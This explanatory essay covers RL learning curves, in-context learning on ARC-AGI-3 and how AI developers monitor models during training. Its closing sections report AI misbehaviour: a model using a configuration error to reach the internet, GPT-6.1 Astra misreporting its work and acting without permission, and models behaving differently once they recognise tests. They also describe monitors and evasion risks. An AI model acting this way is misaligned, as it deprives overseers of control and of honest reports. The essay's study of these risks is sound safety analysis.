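Sun and colleagues used GRPO, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, so the model learns nothing from a group of 16 factories that all fail. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a training procedure that skips a step if every attempt in every group fails.

The chance that a group contains at least one success is the pass@k formula with k = 16. If all the puzzles are equally hard, a step with 48 groups looks like this:

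| Success rate per attempt | Chance of a success in a group of 16 | Groups with a success, out of 48 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.08 |
| 1% | 15% | 7 |
| 10% | 81% | 39 |

At a success rate of 0.01%, only about one step in 13 teaches the model anything. At 10%, most groups do.

This also helps explain why the rise is so steep. Suppose each reinforced success raises the success rate by a fixed percentage of its current value. At 0.02%, successes occur twice as often as at 0.01%, so the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 200 steps, the next takes 100, then 50, then 25. After seven doublings the rate is 1.28%, and about half of the time was spent going from 0.01% to 0.02%. On a graph from 0 to 100%, the line would look flat for nearly 400 steps and then rise sharply, even though the underlying process stayed the same.

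Real training is more complicated, and progress on one puzzle can help with others. *RL Perceptron* (Patel, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analysed a very simple network whose learning curve could be derived mathematically. The network makes a series of yes-or-no decisions and gets a reward only if all of them are right. With 12 decisions, the expected reward stays low for a while and then rises, for a reason similar to the one for five-digit sums. If each decision is right 50% of the time, all 12 are right 0.02% of the time. That figure rises to 1.4% when each decision is right 70% of the time, and to 28% when each is right 90% of the time.

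*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of analysis to a small transformer that can already do each step of a problem but has to learn to put the steps in order. In the paper's theory, the training signal from problems that are too long shrinks exponentially with their length. Shorter problems still provide a signal, and they keep improving the part of the network that longer ones need, even after the score on the shorter ones is nearly perfect. The network soon starts to solve the next problems if they are only slightly longer, but if they are much longer, its score on them plateaus for a long time and then jumps.

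Huang and colleagues tested this by training language models to multiply numbers, rewarding them only for fully correct answers. A model with 1.5 billion weights learned to multiply three- or four-digit numbers with over 90% accuracy within 100 steps. When it trained only on five-digit numbers, it scored zero for all 1,000 steps. When the training problems covered a range of lengths with small gaps between them, accuracy on each length began to improve soon after accuracy on the length below it. With large gaps, accuracy on the next length plateaued for a long time, and accuracy on the longest stayed at zero.

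These results fit the theory well, but multiplication has an unusually neat scale of difficulty. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that harder problems often need different skills, not just more steps. In the COMPR result, for example, puzzles of suitable difficulty didn't help with HAS.

### How much a pass or fail can teach

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord looks at the same problem in terms of information. A pass/fail result carries at most one *bit*, the information in a fair coin toss. It carries that much only if the model succeeds half of the time. For a success rate p, the average is

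information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This gives 0.47 bits per attempt at a success rate of 10%, 0.08 at 1% and 0.0015 at 0.01%. When failure is almost certain, the model learns very little from a failure. In a step with 768 attempts, the model could learn at most 768 bits at a success rate of 50%, but only about one bit at 0.01%.

Pretraining provides far more information. Ord estimates that even late in pretraining, each token of text offers a model around 3 bits. Sun's model could write about 10,000 tokens per answer and get at most one bit from it, while pretraining on the same amount of text could give around 30,000 bits.

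These figures are upper limits, and Ord warns against reading too much into them. A model may not absorb all the available information, and much of it is of little use, like the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website, but whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant. Ord also notes that partial credit can carry more than one bit, though he doubts a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. The HAS warm-up shows another limit of partial credit, which gave the model more information, but about a slightly different goal.

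### Does RL add abilities or sharpen existing ones?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argued that the RL methods of the time mostly made models better at finding solutions they could already produce. It compared models before and after RL on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its RL version did.

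An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen:

| | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate on problem A | 20% | 90% |
| Success rate on problem B | 2% | 0.1% |
| Average pass@1 | 11% | 45% |
| Average pass@128 | 96% | 56% |

RL has made the model much more reliable on A, but the model now hardly ever solves B. Yue and colleagues found something similar during a training run, in which pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

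A model with many attempts can guess the right answer despite faulty reasoning, so the researchers read the reasoning on the hardest problems the base model had solved. On an easy benchmark, 24 of 25 such problems had at least one sound solution. On the AIME, five of six did, excluding one ambiguous case. The programming results are also hard to explain by guessing, since a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

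Yue and colleagues also found that the base model was about as likely to write the RL model's answers as its own more typical ones. This evidence is thin because it covers only two AIME problems. But the pass@k results covered several model families and six RL algorithms, and they are strong evidence that these particular runs mostly sharpened existing abilities. By contrast, a small model trained on a stronger model's answers did better than its base model at every number of attempts, so pass@k could detect an increase in the range of problems a model can solve.

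Sun's result contradicts this less directly than it may seem to. RL with ordinary pass/fail rewards failed on HAS, as expected if RL can only reinforce what the model already does. The model improved only after a warm-up with partial credit, which helped it reach its first full solutions. Yue's team mostly studied problems that the base models could already solve with enough attempts, so their models had less opportunity to solve anything new.

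It is also hard to prove that the HAS ability was absent at the start. A model with a true success rate of 2% on a puzzle will still fail 128 times in a row about 7.5% of the time. If all 100 test puzzles had 128 attempts each and were equally hard, zero successes in 12,800 attempts would put the rate below roughly 0.02%. But even at 0.02%, the model would still produce a correct factory every six or seven training steps.

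Yue and colleagues acknowledge that any model that chooses its words at random will write a correct solution given enough attempts. The difference between sharpening and discovery is therefore partly a matter of degree. A model that goes from fewer than one success in several thousand attempts to nearly 100% has, in practice, gained a new ability. But the model already knew the general idea, so the ability seems to have been partly formed rather than absent. Sun and colleagues don't report whether a few worked HAS solutions in the prompt, or brief fine-tuning on them, would have been enough to bring out the ability.

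Results from training on very little data give some support to the sharpening view. Yiping Wang and colleagues (2025), cited by Huang and colleagues, found notable improvements after RL on a single example. One problem can't teach a model much mathematics, so most of the gain presumably came from abilities the model already had.

Improvements from rewards that have nothing to do with correctness are stranger still. Huang and colleagues cite Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) for these. If a coin toss decides the reward, training should push right and wrong answers up equally often. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) puts this in terms of a quantity J:

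J = share of right answers the checker accepts − share of wrong answers it accepts

If J is above zero, the model improves, and the checker's errors mainly slow it down. If J is below zero, the model gets worse. With random rewards, both shares are equal, so J is zero and the reward alone shouldn't push the model in either direction.

A large gain from random rewards must therefore have another source. Other parts of the training procedure can shift a model's habits, and a small shift may be enough if the model was failing for a superficial reason. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score depended heavily on the prompt, which shows how much a model could gain from such a shift.

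*Contamination* can also raise a model's score without improving its reasoning. If the pretraining text included the test questions and their answers, a change of habits might just lead the model to recall them more often. Researchers can guard against this by using newly generated problems, as Sun and colleagues did. Neither contamination nor random rewards easily explains their HAS result, because the model needed an accurate checker and went from zero to almost 100% on puzzles that had never been published.

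The dispute continued in 2026. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that RL with a suitable progression of problems can take a model beyond its base model's abilities. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, describes training on school mathematics as sharpening a model that already knew some arithmetic, with performance levelling off at around 95%. Huang and colleagues call the evidence mixed and cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues, which found real gains mainly when pretraining had left room for improvement and the problems were just beyond the model's ability. This seems the most plausible reading, and it would explain both Yue's results and Sun's.

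### What an observer could have measured

During the 450 steps, the average reward would have looked flat and near zero. But Sun and colleagues report only that the success rate was below 1%, so it could have risen 90-fold in that time, from 0.01% to 0.9%.

An engineer could have looked for such a rise without running extra attempts by counting successes over many steps. Twenty steps contain 15,360 attempts, of which about 1.5 would succeed at a success rate of 0.01%, about 15 at 0.1%, and about 154 at 1%. On a logarithmic scale, where each tenfold increase takes up the same space, this would be a clear upward trend. *What Broke & Why* also recommends tracking the share of groups in which all the rewards are equal, which shows how much of each step the model can learn from. With 16 attempts per group, this share falls from 99.8% at a success rate of 0.01% to 85% at 1%.

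The engineer could also have kept recording partial credit after it stopped being the reward, since the program already ran each factory on every test tape. Another option was to plot results for short and long sequences separately. If Huang's theory applies to HAS, the model should have started to find sequences like RYY before longer ones like GGRBB.

These measures don't help much if there are no successes and partial credit is flat. In that case, the engineer could write a correct solution and check how likely each checkpoint is to produce it. Yue and colleagues' measure of this is *perplexity*:

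perplexity = exp(−average of log P)

where P is the probability the model gives to each token of the solution, given the ones before it. A perplexity of 1 means that the model would be certain to write exactly this text. Suppose a solution is 200 tokens long and its perplexity falls from 1.10 to 1.05. The chance that the model writes it word for word is perplexity^(−200), so it rises from about 1 in 190 million to 1 in 17,000. Neither would be likely to show up in a batch of 768 attempts, but the measurement would show a large improvement. It does require a known solution, and the model might be learning to write a different one.

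Reading the factories would have been useful too. The untrained model's factory for BRRR rejected the robot at the first wrong colour, while the trained model's went back to an earlier state. A short script could have counted how many factories went back like this at each step. But someone would have needed to know that this was what the earlier factories lacked, which is much easier to see after reading the finished solution.

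Nobody has published these measurements for the 450 steps, so we don't know which of them would have changed. Patel and colleagues could track their simple network exactly with two numbers, but only because they had the perfect network to compare it with. Forecasting the outcome would have been even harder, because in both HAS and PREPEND partial credit rose and then levelled off with almost no complete solutions. An engineer watching the two warm-ups would have had little reason to expect success in one and failure in the other.

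## Learning a new game without any training: ARC-AGI-3

A trained language model can also learn something new within a single session without any change to its weights. It learns from its *context*, the text it receives as input, which includes a record of the session so far. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. ARC-AGI-3, a collection of computer games that the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests this kind of learning with games that players have never seen.

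### A game without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. On each turn, the player presses one of up to five keys, undoes the last move or clicks on a cell. The game changes only when the player acts, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that the designers also left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so players need little more than a basic sense of objects, shapes and simple physics.

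Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later levels combine several rules. In the first level of a game called ls20, random moves win once in 355 attempts. The designers generally limited random wins to one in 10,000 attempts, but allowed some leeway for the first level.

The public game tu93 is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, dealt with it in a set-up where it could write and run code:

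1. Astra started with how to move around and wrote a program, `maze_solver.py`, to find routes.
2. It added the rules for fighting in `combat_solver.py`.
3. It wrote `patrol_solver.py` to model how the patrols move.
4. It used `sync_state.py` to compare its predictions with what the game actually showed.

The comparison in the last step lets Astra correct its rules. If Astra predicts that a patrol will turn left but the next picture shows that the patrol went straight, the rule for patrols must be wrong, and Astra can change it before planning another route.

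### Counting actions

When ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, it means that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished every level. It dropped the games that didn't meet this standard. A typical person doesn't solve them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The testers learned quickly, though, since half of all attempts lasted less than 7.4 minutes.

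The score depends on the number of actions a player uses, including those spent on finding out how the game works. For each level,

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline, the number that the middle player needed among the people who finished that level. A cap keeps one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the fifth has five times the weight of the first.

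Suppose people need 10 actions for each of the five levels. A model finishes the first three in 10, 20 and 40 actions and fails the other two. Its level scores are 100%, 25%, 6.25%, 0 and 0, and its score for the game is

(1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 6.25%) ÷ 15 ≈ 11%

ARC Prize ends an attempt at a level after the model has taken five times as many actions as a human, when completing the level would earn only 4%. A model that would have completed it with six times as many actions as a human therefore scores zero, the same as a model that learned nothing.

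The score doesn't measure anything a model does between actions. Astra's best run on the 55 games that ARC Prize uses for official scores cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. So a model can score as more efficient than people and still cost far more.

### From 0.5% to nearly 100% in six months

These were the main results up to September:

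| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The March figure comes from ARC Prize's April revision of its paper. The Standard harness is ARC Prize's minimal software for connecting a model to the games. The Provider Adapter harness adds memory features that the model's developer designed for it.

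The figure of 0.50% is very low even for this strict scoring rule. A model that finished only the introductory level of every five-level game, as efficiently as people do, would score 1/15, or 6.7%. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, did no better than Opus 4.6. Then ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported that the model scored much higher and beat five public games that no model had beaten before.

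ARC Prize's *Results* lists four more scores near the top. Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.46% in October. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 97.72%, Gemini 4 Carbon 99.09% and GPT-6.2 100.00%. The table has no column for the harness, so these scores may not be comparable with Astra's 62.7%. From 7 October to 20 November, no model on the list scored between 6% and 97%. Claude Haiku 5.5, for instance, scored 2.82%, but it scored 61.3% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test that used still pictures instead of games.

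This gap fits ARC Prize's explanation that a leading model usually plays about as efficiently as a person once it has worked out the rules. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people even when they could win. At its maximum reasoning setting and with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average.

The rise from March to September came from months of work by developers, which produced models with different weights. This is separate from what a model learns within a game, which starts afresh each time the model opens one and changes no weights. One can measure this learning by comparing the number of actions a player takes on a first attempt with the fewest needed by someone who already knows the rules. If a level takes at least 20 actions and a newcomer uses 50, about 30 of those were exploration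 or mistakes.

### What the harness contributes

A language model doesn't retain earlier turns by itself, so on every turn the harness has to send it the information it needs about the game so far. OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and found that ARC Prize's harness lost information in two ways.

The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action. The model could still see its past moves and brief notes, but it had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. At one character per cell, that is room for about 42 snapshots of the grid. People need around 50 actions for level 6 of the game vc33, so a model that played equally well would lose the start of the level before finishing it.

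OpenAI kept the private reasoning and replaced the deletion with *compaction*, which summarises older parts of a long conversation. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only about a sixth as much text. OpenAI has an obvious interest in a higher score, and the public games are easier than the official ones. But ARC Prize later found a similar effect on the official games, where it tested Astra with both harnesses:

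| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the Provider Adapter. Even the setting with no reasoning gained more than 60 points. If that setting really switches private reasoning off, the gain can't come from keeping the reasoning and must come from how the adapter handles long conversations.

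Reading the grid may also be part of the difficulty. *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark of text games, rebuilt five public ARC-AGI-3 games with short text strings instead of pictures. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 0.40% on the official games in March, cleared every level of all five. The copies weren't exact, because some of the puzzles are spatial. Short strings also take up much less of the context than a grid of 4,096 cells, so the result could have as much to do with memory as with vision.

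### The dispute over Astra's score

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on Astra as the first artificial general intelligence (AGI). According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, many researchers objected that Astra's top score relied on software that rival developers can't use. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still about eight times Sol's 7.8%.

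The Standard harness seems fair for comparing models, but the Provider Adapter result is more informative about whether Astra can learn a new game, because letting a model remember what happened earlier doesn't give it hints about the game. Some harnesses do contain hints, such as one that researchers at Duke University built while looking at three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, tr87, but left it at 0.0% on bp35. *ARC-AGI-3* gives this as a reason for keeping specially designed harnesses off the official leaderboard.

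A more serious doubt is whether the models had trained on similar games before the test. ARC Prize believes that some developers' training data, deliberately or not, included a great many puzzles like those in its two earlier tests. Gemini 3 Deep Think, for example, used the right colours for the numbers in an ARC puzzle without being told which colour each number stood for. Developers could similarly generate thousands of games like those in ARC-AGI-3 and train on them. A model trained this way would still have to learn each official game during play, but its training would already have covered much of what such games tend to involve. Outsiders can't check for such training without access to the data.

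ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. The games have fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most real tasks.

### How a fixed network learns from its context

A network's weights can store a procedure for using whatever appears in the context. The best-understood procedure of this kind is the one that induction heads use to continue repeated text. Suppose the context consists of four made-up words,

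zib mok tal zib

and the model has to predict the fifth. The words are meaningless, so the weights can't contain the answer. Two attention heads find it together:

1. The *previous-token head*, in an early layer, adds to each word's internal activity a record of the word before it. The second word now carries the information "mok, after zib" and the third "tal, after mok".
2. The induction head, in a later layer, starts from the last word, "zib", and searches for an earlier position that carries "after zib". It finds the second word.
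3. It copies the word from that position, which makes "mok" the most likely next word.

If the context were "zib tal mok zib", the same weights would predict "tal". In this small sense, the model has learned from the context which word follows "zib", and it loses this information once the context is gone.

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (Kendiukhov, 2025) summarises the classic study of 34 transformers by Olsson and colleagues (2022). In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and at the same time the model became much better at using its context.

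The researchers measured this by how much better a model predicts words late in a text than words near the beginning. The difference in loss rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. Since the loss is −ln(p), the model went from giving a late word at most about 1.16 times the probability of an early one (e^0.15) to giving it about 1.5 times (e^0.4).

The shared timing did not prove that induction heads caused the improvement in in-context learning, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. When they changed the network's design to help induction heads form, the improvement shifted to match. When they switched off the induction heads in small models, in-context learning fell sharply. For large models, they had only correlations. Baherwani and colleagues added causal evidence about larger networks by transplanting attention patterns between Pythia checkpoints.

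In-context learning can also fade during training. Singh and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to label images. The networks could either look up a label in the examples in their context or store the labels in their weights. They first learned to use the context, but with more training they switched to the stored labels and lost the ability to use new labels given in context. The switch was not visible in the training loss, which kept falling throughout.

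Continuing a repeated sequence is much simpler than working out the rules of a game. Induction heads show that a network with fixed weights can learn from its context, but they don't explain how Astra learned to predict the patrols in tu93. Astra can also write down a conclusion and read it again on a later turn, which a small transformer can't do.

### A robot skill in the form of code

What a model learns can outlast the session if the model stores it outside the context. In November 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, presented robots whose new skills are programs written by AI agents, unlike robots that learn by practice or demonstration.

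Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能* ("AI agents let robots quickly master new skills"), describes one of their experiments, in which a robot had to wipe ink off a metal rod with a sponge:

1. The researchers gave Astra a video of a real robot doing the job and access to a physics simulator.
2. In less than an hour, Astra built and refined a simulation that reproduced the video, including the way the sponge deforms under pressure.
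3. The AI then wrote a control program by connecting separate skills, such as finding an object, planning a grasp and moving the gripper around obstacles.
4. It ran the program many times in the simulation and revised the parts that failed.
5. The researchers transferred the program to a real robot, which wiped the rod successfully.

In one test, the robot misjudged the weight of the rod and knocked it over. The researchers gave the AI a video of the failure, and it corrected the simulation, adjusted the program and tested it again. The hour covers only the simulation, so the whole skill took longer. The skill also relied on an existing library of basic skills.

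Ambi Robotics, which makes parcel-sorting robots, already uses the method. According to Zhang, updates based on it run on about 30% of the company's robots in the United States and let each robot sort over 15,000 more parcels a year. That is about 41 more a day, but the size of the improvement is hard to judge without knowing how many parcels a robot sorted before.

Centrum.cz's *AI dokáže sama vylepšovat roboty* reports on RoboArchitect, a system that improves robots without changing the weights of their AI models. A programming AI studies a robot's failed attempts and rewrites the software around the models. The robots' average success rate in unfamiliar scenes rose from 9.7% to 43.3%.

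### Skills that leave no trace in the weights

Even a complete set of Astra's checkpoints would not contain the program for wiping the rod or the rules of a game that Astra first encountered after training. Engineers could have each checkpoint play games it hasn't seen to find out when Astra became good at learning games in general. But one run through the official games costs about $19,000 at customer prices, so testing 50 checkpoints would cost nearly $1 million.

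People have to examine a session to follow what a model learns in it. Researchers reviewed 160 replays for ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, each showing the model's actions alongside its reasoning. BestHub's *Why GPT‑5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 Score Below 1% on ARC‑AGI‑3* describes an attempt at the game ka59 in which Opus finished the first level in 37 actions under the false assumption that a click teleports its character. Opus then failed the next level. The first level's result alone would have suggested that Opus understood the game.

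The notes a model saves for itself can be even more precise. In the game s5i5, Astra wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", a plan for changing the lengths of two coloured mechanisms in a certain order. An observer could compare such notes from turn to turn, see when a new rule appears and check whether the next moves follow it.

But notes may leave out things the model acts on. The Provider Adapter, the harness with which Astra learned best, also passes the model's private reasoning from one request to the next in a form that ARC Prize can't read, so outsiders can see less of what Astra learns with it.

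Programs are easier to inspect. An engineer can compare two versions of a robot's program line by line and run both on the same test. Ken Goldberg, who led the Berkeley research, says in Alto Adige's *Al via i programmi di IA per controllare i robot* that engineers can interpret the programs to adjust and verify them. Reading a program still has limits, because its results also depend on whether its assumptions about the world are right. In the Berkeley experiment, the mistake about the rod's weight became apparent when the real robot knocked the rod over.

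## How developers check a model while it trains

Most researchers in the earlier cases studied checkpoints after training had ended. The companies that train the largest models also have to decide during a run whether to continue it. Their published safety policies describe how they make this decision. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, these policies typically schedule tests during training as well as before and after a model's release.

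### Scheduling by computation or by calendar

A developer can schedule tests by date or by how much computation has gone into a model. Developers usually measure that computation as *effective compute*, which counts a more efficient training method as extra computation.

| Policy | Date | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0 | September 2023 | Tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, or every three months |
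| OpenAI, first framework | December 2023 | Tests at least at every doubling of effective compute |
| Anthropic, version 2.0 | October 2024 | Tests at every fourfold increase, or after six months of improvements made after training |
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | February 2026 | A published report every three to six months |

OpenAI planned to fine-tune the model for a dangerous ability before testing for it, according to *OpenAI preparedness framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. This helps reveal abilities that ordinary prompts don't bring out.

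The difference between doubling and a fourfold increase matters if an ability can appear quickly. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* points out that in-context learning emerged fully over a fivefold increase in computation, and argues that something else could change a model's risks over a threefold increase or less. If the change is equally likely to start anywhere on a logarithmic scale, the chance that a test at every fourfold increase falls within a threefold one is

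log 3 ÷ log 4 ≈ 79%

About one such change in five would begin and end between two tests. If developers tested at every doubling, at least one test would always fall within the change.

Anthropic's first policy included a sixfold safety buffer to allow for growth between tests. A model was meant to fail a test while it still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous ability. If a model narrowly passed and its effective compute grew fourfold before the next test, it would still need 1.5 times as much (6 ÷ 4) to reach that ability.

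Version 2.0 dropped the fixed buffer because Anthropic thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. According to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic also lengthened the interval between tests because testing every three months had forced its teams to put frequent tests ahead of more thorough ones and better methods. The longer interval is a reasonable trade-off, since a frequent test that fails to elicit an ability gives little warning of it.

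Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy changed what the schedule applies to. Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its publicly deployed models and any internally deployed ones it thinks add significant risk. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that these reports go further than the system cards for new models because they assess the overall level of risk. But a half-trained checkpoint isn't deployed, so the new schedule sets no date for testing one. Anthropic may well test checkpoints anyway, but outsiders can't tell from the schedule how often.

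If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish how the model affects the latest analysis. It must do the same for a risky internal model within 30 days of deciding that the model belongs in the reports. Version 3.2, the latest as of July 2026, gave the trust that helps oversee the company more power over outside reviews. Anthropic mentions no change to the timing in its summary of that version.

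The conditions for stopping also became narrower. Anthropic had previously committed not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards. Under version 3.0, it will delay development in two situations. The first is when it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and it can't make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risks. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and Anthropic hasn't matched them. A model currently counts as "highly capable" if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one.

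### How much can change between checks

Suppose an ability doubles every four months. Over t months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/4), so the growth between checks is

three months: 2^(3/4) ≈ 1.7

six months: 2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

If the ability is at 40% of the level the developer considers dangerous at one check, it will be at about 67% three months later and about 113% six months later. A developer who checks only every six months would therefore discover the problem after the ability had passed the dangerous level.

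This calculation describes progress across successive models, not a jump within one run. The Manufactoria run, for example, took only a few days, so a quarterly or half-yearly check would probably have missed it. To follow a jump within a run, developers have to schedule checks by training steps or computation.

### What OpenAI asks for before a run continues

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) sets two capability thresholds. A model has High capability if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical capability if it could introduce new ones. Both levels require sufficient safeguards before deployment, but only Critical requires them during development, so a model can reach High without any consequence for its training.

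In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a stricter rule for RL. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any RL run of a leading model. Ideally this would be a *safety case*, an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and admits that safety cases for AI will be difficult to make as rigorous as those already used in aviation and nuclear power.

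The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives some of the details. Developers should:

- check the training data for flaws that would reward hacking, and adjust the graders to penalise it
- track whether the model recognises tests, with set thresholds that block the run
- keep the model's written reasoning away from automated graders, so that it doesn't learn to evade monitors that read it
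- run a live monitor that alerts someone on call and can pause the run automatically.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, adds that the proposal includes alignment tests outside the training environment, analysis of earlier runs, and the ability to roll a model back. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would have to approve the run. He thinks full implementation would be far ahead of current practice but still wouldn't be a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI. The guidelines apply only to RL, while some abrupt transitions, such as the formation of induction heads, happen in pretraining.

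In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) introduced a safety review that a model must pass to move from research to internal use, and another before its release. During training, OpenAI also measures *monitorability*, or how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model that plans to cheat is more monitorable if it writes the plan down.

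OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes the most direct check. Monitors flag misaligned behaviour during reinforcement learning, and the company tracks the flags across training steps to help decide whether to continue or modify the run. This record is closer to a learning curve than the results of tests every few months, and it uses material the run already produces.

The number of answers a monitor flags can be hard to interpret. R1-Zero generated 8,192 answers at a time. If one answer in 1,000 contained some bad behaviour, a batch would have about eight cases. A monitor that caught all of them but also wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless answers would raise about 82 false alarms. If the bad behaviour doubled, the total number of flags would rise only from 90 to 98, which is well within the random variation between batches. Engineers would have to average over many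 batches or investigate the flags individually.

### What has stopped training so far

OpenAI announced pauses in training in 2026, none of which were triggered by a scheduled test crossing a threshold. In August, it described a two-week pause in RL on the latest models it intended to deploy, while it strengthened its research environments and monitoring. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold for longer and used smaller runs to study the models' behaviour and check the safeguards. In September, it paused training of its most capable models after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access. That training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

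Test results stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. But thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further RL runs. The tests led the company to discard one version of the model after it had finished training.

### When the hardest tasks run out

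A test can track learning only while some of its tasks are neither trivial nor impossible for the model. METR's suite for measuring time horizons has 228 tasks, but only five would take a person 16 hours or longer. This is one reason estimates for the strongest models are so uncertain. Even under METR's usual scoring rule, the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ranges from 5 to 40 hours.

With five tasks, each extra success raises the score by 20 percentage points. If a checkpoint solves three of the five, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 15% to 95%. A later checkpoint that solves four might be much better or might have been lucky. Repeating each task many times would reduce the effect of luck, but it wouldn't show how the model does on other long tasks.

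New long tasks are expensive to make. Suppose METR wanted 100 tasks that take 40 hours each, with three people attempting each one to establish how long it takes. That would require

100 × 40 × 3 = 12,000 hours

or about six years of full-time work for one person. If abilities doubled every four months, the models' time horizon would go from 16 hours to 40 in a little over five months, so the suite might not stay difficult for long.

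### When the model recognises a test

A model may also behave differently because it realises that it is being tested, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental RL run.

Changes in how often a model suspects it is being tested can distort comparisons between checkpoints. Suppose a model behaves well whenever it suspects a test, but only half the time otherwise. If it suspected a test 2% of the time, it would score 51% on a test of good behaviour, and if that rose to 20.6%, it would score about 60%. An engineer would see improvement, though the model would behave no better in real use.

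Such models do not always look safer in tests than they are in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, tested how six OpenAI models responded to warnings and restrictions during long tasks, then looked for comparable situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests than in real use.

Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* ("OpenAI admitted that its AI models detect when they are evaluated") (2026) reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, but also in 4.6% to 23.5% of real cases.

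A model's belief about the purpose of the test seems to have mattered more than whether it noticed the test. Models that correctly guessed that the aim was to see whether they respect warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Those that thought they had to resist malicious instructions hidden in the task succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they mistook the genuine warning for a trick.

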